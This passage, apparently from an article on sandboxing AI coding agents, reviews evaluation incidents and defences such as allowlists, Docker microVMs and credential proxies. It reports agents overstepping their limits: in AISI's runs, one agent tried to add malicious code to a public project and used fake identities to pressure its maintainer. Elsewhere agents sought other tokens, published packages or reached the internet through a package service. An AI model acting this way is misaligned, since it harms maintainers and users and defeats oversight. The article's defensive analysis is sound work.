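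Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to verify before each evaluation that the environment can reach only the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside that environment. Its own evaluations now also include a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape the environment.

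The company also recommends changing the prompts to say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open. In that case the statement about access is false, and it can lead the model to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

### Why the two failures need different checks

A test that tried to open an outside website from within the sandbox would have immediately exposed the fault in Anthropic's environments. OpenAI's environments could have passed the same test, because the agents got out through a service they were supposed to use.

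OpenAI needed to either restrict the package service's own connections or give the agents a copy of the packages on a server with no route to the internet. Neither change would have helped Anthropic, whose test machines could reach the internet directly.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access during a cybersecurity challenge so that they could download tools. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

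| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and says none of the agents escaped the sandbox.

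The 8.2% applies only to this challenge under these conditions. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The rate also can't be compared with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because all of AISI's agents had internet access and Anthropic doesn't say how many of its runs did.

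An allowlist would probably have prevented some of these actions, because the agent used an anonymity network and a file-transfer service, which it may not have needed for downloading tools. But the agent tried to add malicious code on GitHub, where many tools are published, so an allowlist made for this challenge could easily have included GitHub.

AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also says staff will have to justify internet access for an evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

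### How far this applies to a developer's laptop

These agents were told to attack a target, while a coding agent is usually told to fix or build something. They also lacked many of the safeguards in released products. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

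Both companies have an interest in showing that their products are safe, and OpenAI's post does not give the rates behind its comparison. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often auto mode would miss such behaviour. Still, the conditions were so different that AISI's 8.2% is almost no guide to how often a coding agent would misuse a laptop's network connection.

Ordinary tasks can also become impossible, for example when a test is broken or a login fails, as it did for the agent in the July 2026 incidents that looked for other tokens. Prompt injection can give a coding agent a harmful goal. A leak from a laptop with SSH keys and private code could be more damaging than one from a test machine that held only fictional data.

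The network faults could occur with any model. Many companies have an internal package service like OpenAI's, and developers can easily assume a connection is closed when it isn't, as with the command sandbox's default allowlist in bypass mode.

### An allowlist for an ordinary project

The earlier JavaScript project has an access token for a payment provider in its `.env` file, and its tests connect to the provider's test system. The developer asks a coding agent in a command sandbox to update a library and run the tests. The first draft of the allowlist has six entries. The names containing `.example` are invented.

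| Entry and purpose | What data could go there? | What could the service do for the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `registry.npmjs.org`, for public packages | Any readable file, as part of a published package | Deliver outside code to the laptop or distribute the agent's code to strangers |
| `packages.company.example`, for the company's packages | Any readable file, if the service accepts uploads | Pass files to other agents or, if it has a flaw, contact other systems |
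| `github.com`, for fetching and pushing code | Any readable file, including to a public repository | Start automated jobs or send proposed changes to other people's projects |
| `test.payments.example`, for the tests | Customer details or other text in a test order | Create payments or send emails, if the token permits it |
| `*.storage.example`, for test images | Any readable file, to any customer's storage | Make the files available for public download |
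| `docs.library.example`, for instructions | Anything included in a request to the site | Very little, if it only serves fixed pages |

The storage entry is the easiest to remove. It covers every customer of the storage provider, but the project needs only a few images, which the developer copies into the project folder. The documentation entry is also unnecessary, because the agent can read the site with its web tool, which has separate permission rules.

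The developer can also remove `github.com` from the allowlist if they fetch the code before the session and push the changes themselves after reviewing them. This takes slightly more work, but sandboxed commands then have no permitted route to GitHub. If the agent has to push code itself, the entry has to stay, and data could still leak through it.

The agent needs at least one package service to update the library. The public registry accepts packages from anyone with an account, so an agent could publish code there, as Mythos 5 did on a similar registry for Python. The company's service can refuse uploads from agents, but a flaw in that service might give an agent access to the company's network. The company's service is the better choice if the company keeps it updated and lets it contact only the registries it copies from. Otherwise, the public registry may be safer, since it has no special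 access to the company's systems.

The payment provider must stay on the allowlist because the tests depend on it. The developer replaces the token in `.env` with one that works only on the test system and can't move real money. A proxy outside the sandbox could hold the token instead. Neither change stops the agent from putting other information in a test order, so real customer data should not be in the project folder.

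If the company's package service meets those conditions, the final list has two entries, `packages.company.example` and `test.payments.example`. Before starting the task, the developer asks the agent to run a command that contacts an unlisted site. The connection should fail or trigger an approval prompt. This check would reveal an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests, but not a flaw in the package service. To detect misuse of that service, the company would have to monitor the service's outgoing connections for any that don't come from package downloads.

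## Docker Sandboxes and the risks a separate kernel leaves

In the payment example, a proxy outside the sandbox could hold the token so that the agent never had a copy. Docker Sandboxes include such a proxy and run each coding agent in its own microVM. Docker launched them in 2026 as a separate product from its containers. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says in Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand". He is promoting the newer product, but his claim has some support because developers tend to loosen container settings.

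### One virtual machine per agent

A developer starts a sandbox by running a command such as `sbx run claude` in the project folder. The program boots a microVM with its own Linux kernel, shares the project folder with it and starts Claude Code inside. According to Docker, the agent has `sudo` rights there, so it can install system packages. Docker also starts agents without approval prompts by default.

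Each microVM has its own Docker Engine, the background program (daemon) that builds and runs containers. The agent can use it to build an image or start a test database, but can't reach the host's containers. The developer therefore doesn't need to mount the host's Docker socket.

The network rules are outside the microVM, so an agent with `sudo` can't edit them, whereas in the Trail of Bits container it could change the firewall. Outgoing TCP connections, which carry web and Git traffic, pass through a proxy on the host that blocks any destination the rules don't permit.

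| Weak container setting | What Docker Sandboxes do instead | What the agent can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Docker socket mounted | Provide a private Docker Engine | Control any container in its own microVM |
| Privileged mode | Confine administrative powers to the microVM's kernel | Change anything inside the microVM |
| Unrestricted `sudo` | Keep the network rules on the host | Contact any permitted destination |
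| Home directory mounted | Share only the project and any folders the user adds | Read and, by default, change the project |
| Keys mounted or copied in | Keep the keys on the host | Use the keys, and read any in project files |

Some connections to the host remain. Docker warns that local MCP servers run on the host with the user's permissions, so a server that starts a container uses the host's Docker Engine. Sandboxes can share a folder of skills, which are saved instructions and scripts for agents. If one sandbox has write access to that folder, its agent can change what an agent in another sandbox later runs. Programs in a sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard, and Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting.

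### Why a separate kernel narrows the risk

Virtual machines have had escapes too. *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of published vulnerabilities, includes a critical flaw that let code in a sandbox on macOS read and change the host's files.

A separate kernel still leaves an attacker fewer ways to reach the host. A single flaw in the shared kernel can let an attacker escape a container. In a microVM, taking over the sandbox's kernel gives an attacker little, because the agent already has administrator rights inside. The attacker still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the services that connect the microVM to the host. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, which describes a trial by the university's developers, calls this "a materially stronger boundary".

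The published flaws fit this explanation. By November 12, 2026, stack.watch listed 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes for the year, with an average severity of 6.6 out of 10. Most of the descriptions concern the sandbox's connections to the host, such as shared files, network rules and credentials, and none mentions a flaw in the sandbox's kernel. The count doesn't show whether the product is safer than a container, since a new product may attract more scrutiny than an old one. Docker wrote its own software for running the microVMs, and Prasakis lists the product as closed source, so outsiders have fewer ways to check it.

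The separate kernel adds less on a Mac than on Linux. Linux containers can't run directly on macOS, so Docker Desktop, Docker's application for developers' computers, already runs them inside a Linux virtual machine. The private Docker Engine may matter as much on a Mac as on Linux. In August 2025, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop that let a malicious container control the Docker Engine even if nobody had mounted the socket. That control could expose the user's files. An agent that takes over the engine in its own microVM controls only the containers in that microVM.

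Prasakis distinguishes between the boundary that protects the host and the one that protects the sandbox's data and outside systems. A separate kernel strengthens only the first. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet through the package service, and it doesn't limit what an agent can do with a key.

### How the proxy adds credentials

Docker's proxy works much like credential masking in Claude Code's command sandbox. An agent's requests to its model contain a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, instead of the API key. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy checks whether the user has stored a key for the destination service. If so, it retrieves the key, usually from the operating system's password store, and adds it to the request.

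In April 2026, Daytona, a company that runs sandboxes in the cloud, disclosed in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that anyone with shell access to a sandbox could copy the API credential inside it and impersonate the account that had launched the sandbox. The problem affected sandboxes where users had administrator rights. Docker's agents also have these rights, but they would find only a placeholder instead of the credential.

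A real token can still end up in a Docker sandbox. If a developer signs in through the browser from a third-party agent, the sandbox stores the resulting token. A kit, the file that defines an agent's tools, credentials and network rules, can also turn off the masking of login tokens.

Docker handles SSH keys differently. Many developers' machines run an SSH agent, a small non-AI program that holds SSH keys and signs login requests with them. Docker connects the sandbox to this program by default. Processes inside the sandbox can request signatures but can't copy the private key.

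### CVE-2026-136998

A flaw in this credential system, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. A changed third-party agent kit could cause the proxy to send credentials to destinations the user had not approved. Version 0.55.0, which Docker released on November 30, 2026, restricts credentials to approved destinations.

According to PCQuest, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test credential for Anthropic. The flaw affected 13 integrations that share the same code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. A stolen model key could lead to large bills, and a stolen GitHub token could expose private code.

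PCQuest reports that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. This doesn't show that nobody exploited the flaw, and evidence for that may be hard to get. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the logs showed an allowed connection but not whether the proxy had added a key to it. A developer who used a third-party kit with an affected version therefore can't rule out a leak by reading the logs. Replacing the keys is safer and takes only a few minutes per service.

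The attack did not require escaping the microVM, so even a perfect hypervisor would not have prevented it. As with the standing permission for `make clean`, the user's approval stays in force after somebody changes what it covers. Docker accepts kits only from listed sources, by default only Docker Hub, its public library, but a kit can change while its source stays the same.

Docker asks users to approve a credential's destinations when they first run a third-party kit in the newer format. According to Docker, kits in the older format receive the credentials they declare without this approval. A developer who wants to control where keys go should therefore check a kit's format before running it.

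stack.watch lists two other flaws in how Docker Sandboxes handled credentials, both published on October 8. One could expose the data in a request to an attacker's account. The other could return a user's real login tokens to the sandbox. The proxy is an attractive target because it can use every key the developer has stored. It still seems much better than putting the keys in the sandbox, where a hostile program could copy them without finding any flaw.

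### Stealing a key and using it

The proxy prevents an agent from stealing a key, a benefit that an article on DZone sums up as "You cannot steal what you never had." The agent can still do harm with the key, because the proxy adds it to harmful requests as well as useful ones if the destination is permitted.

A thief with a copied key can use it from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it, while an agent behind the proxy can use the key only from the sandbox and only at the permitted destinations. Stopping the sandbox ends the agent's access but doesn't undo what it did, such as deleting branches, publishing code or completing payments. If the key allows administrative changes, the agent could also give another account access that continues after the session.

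The same is true of SSH. An agent that can request signatures can log in to any permitted server that accepts the developer's key. It can also sign commits in the developer's name if the signing key is loaded. A developer who doesn't need Git over SSH or signed commits can turn the connection off.

A credential's permissions limit the damage whether an attacker steals it or an agent misuses it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports two flaws in Amazon's software for running AI-written code. They could have let attackers run commands in a sandbox and read temporary Amazon credentials. The security company BeyondTrust, which described the flaws in September 2026, said they did not break the Firecracker microVM's isolation. The permissions the customer had granted determined what an attacker could have done next. BeyondTrust also noted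 that the activity could look legitimate in Amazon's logs. A coding agent's misuse of a GitHub token would be similarly hard to recognise, since GitHub would receive valid requests made with the developer's own token.

Docker justifies running agents without prompts by saying, "The sandbox is the safety, not the prompt". This is reasonable for the host's files, which the microVM protects, but less convincing when the agent has a GitHub token and can delete branches on GitHub's servers.

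### A GitHub token with broad or narrow scope

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in the JavaScript project, push the fix to a new branch and open a pull request. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* suggests supplying the token from the developer's GitHub command-line program. The agent can then work on GitHub as it would from the host. In this example, that token covers 40 repositories and lets the developer change each one's settings.

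The developer could instead create a token that covers only this repository, permits code changes and pull requests, and expires after a day. Either token stays on the host, where the agent can't copy it.

| What goes wrong | Broad token | Narrow token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes branches it wrongly thinks are old | It can do so in any of the 40 repositories | It can do so only in this one |
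| Injected instructions ask for private code from another project | The agent can download it | GitHub refuses |
| Injected instructions ask the agent to make a repository public | The agent can do so | GitHub refuses |
| A flaw in the proxy leaks the token | A thief can use all 40 repositories until someone revokes the token | A thief can use one repository for up to a day |

The narrow token is the more important protection in this example because it improves every row. The proxy improves only the last row, by making a leak less likely.

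In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, stole GitHub tokens from developers who installed them, and used the tokens to make the victims' private repositories public. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked secrets from 1,079 compromised repositories, according to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, a Japanese news report. An agent behind a proxy could change the same setting without having a copy of the token, if the token permitted it.

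The developer can also give the sandbox no GitHub token, let the agent work in a clone, and push the result after reviewing it. This is the safest arrangement, and it adds only a minute or two to a single bug fix.

Docker's default settings make a broad token riskier. According to Docker, a stored token is available to every sandbox the developer creates afterwards, unless they assign it to a particular one. A token stored for this project could therefore be available to an agent that later examines a stranger's code.

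### Setup, speed and compatibility

Docker lowers two of the barriers found in Prasakis's survey, file sharing and setting up tools again. The shared project folder avoids copying files, and ready-made environments for common agents reduce setup. A developer with unusual tools still has to install them in the sandbox or write a kit.

Prasakis also compared SideKernel with similar products. Of the 21 other sandboxes he listed, only five ran coding agents in local microVMs on a Mac: Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox, Shuru, SmolVM and VibeBox. He tested 23 features related to the survey's barriers, such as whether file changes appear on both sides. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel scored highest.

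A pass meant that the sandbox had a documented feature for the task, regardless of how easy or fast it was to use, so the scores are a poor measure of the time a developer would lose. Prasakis also built SideKernel, chose the tests and improved the product in response to the results, which makes its high score less surprising. To limit bias, he set the passing criteria before each round of tests.

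Start-up time is probably not a serious obstacle. Docker says its local sandboxes start in seconds, and Help Net Security reports that the cloud version starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Both figures are Docker's own claims, but even ten seconds would hardly matter for a task that takes an hour.

Container images could cause longer delays. A new sandbox can't use images already on the host, so the agent has to download or build them again, and deleting the sandbox deletes its copies. Keeping one sandbox for a project avoids the repetition, but it also keeps anything harmful that an earlier session installed.

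Several microVMs running at once can also strain a laptop's memory. Docker lists a cloud sandbox with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory at $0.28 an hour, or $2.24 for an eight-hour night, not including the cost of the model. For most companies, that is small compared with the cost of the developer's time.

The sandbox runs Linux, so an agent can't use it to build an iPhone app with Apple's tools. Programs that send UDP traffic need an experimental setting, and the agent can reach a service on the host only if that connection is permitted. Projects that need the graphics processor may have to use a container instead, as in Winninger's setup.

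Network rules also take work. The University of Cambridge's sandboxes initially allow a limited list of common development services, and a kit stored with each project's code adds the other domains it needs. Colleagues can review a new domain before the team accepts it, and developers don't each have to configure the list. The university describes the approach as provisional.

Some developers will prefer a tool that restricts programs on the host directly. One such tool, nono, uses Seatbelt on macOS and a similar feature, Landlock, on Linux, so developers don't have to set up a second operating system. Amiet (2026) compares it with Docker Sandboxes in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but doesn't say the same of Seatbelt, because that comparison depends on which attacks the user wants to stop.

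Docker Sandboxes are most clearly worth their drawbacks when an agent builds container images. For short tasks in a trusted project that doesn't use Docker, a command sandbox that blocks access to keys may be enough, and developers are more likely to keep it turned on.
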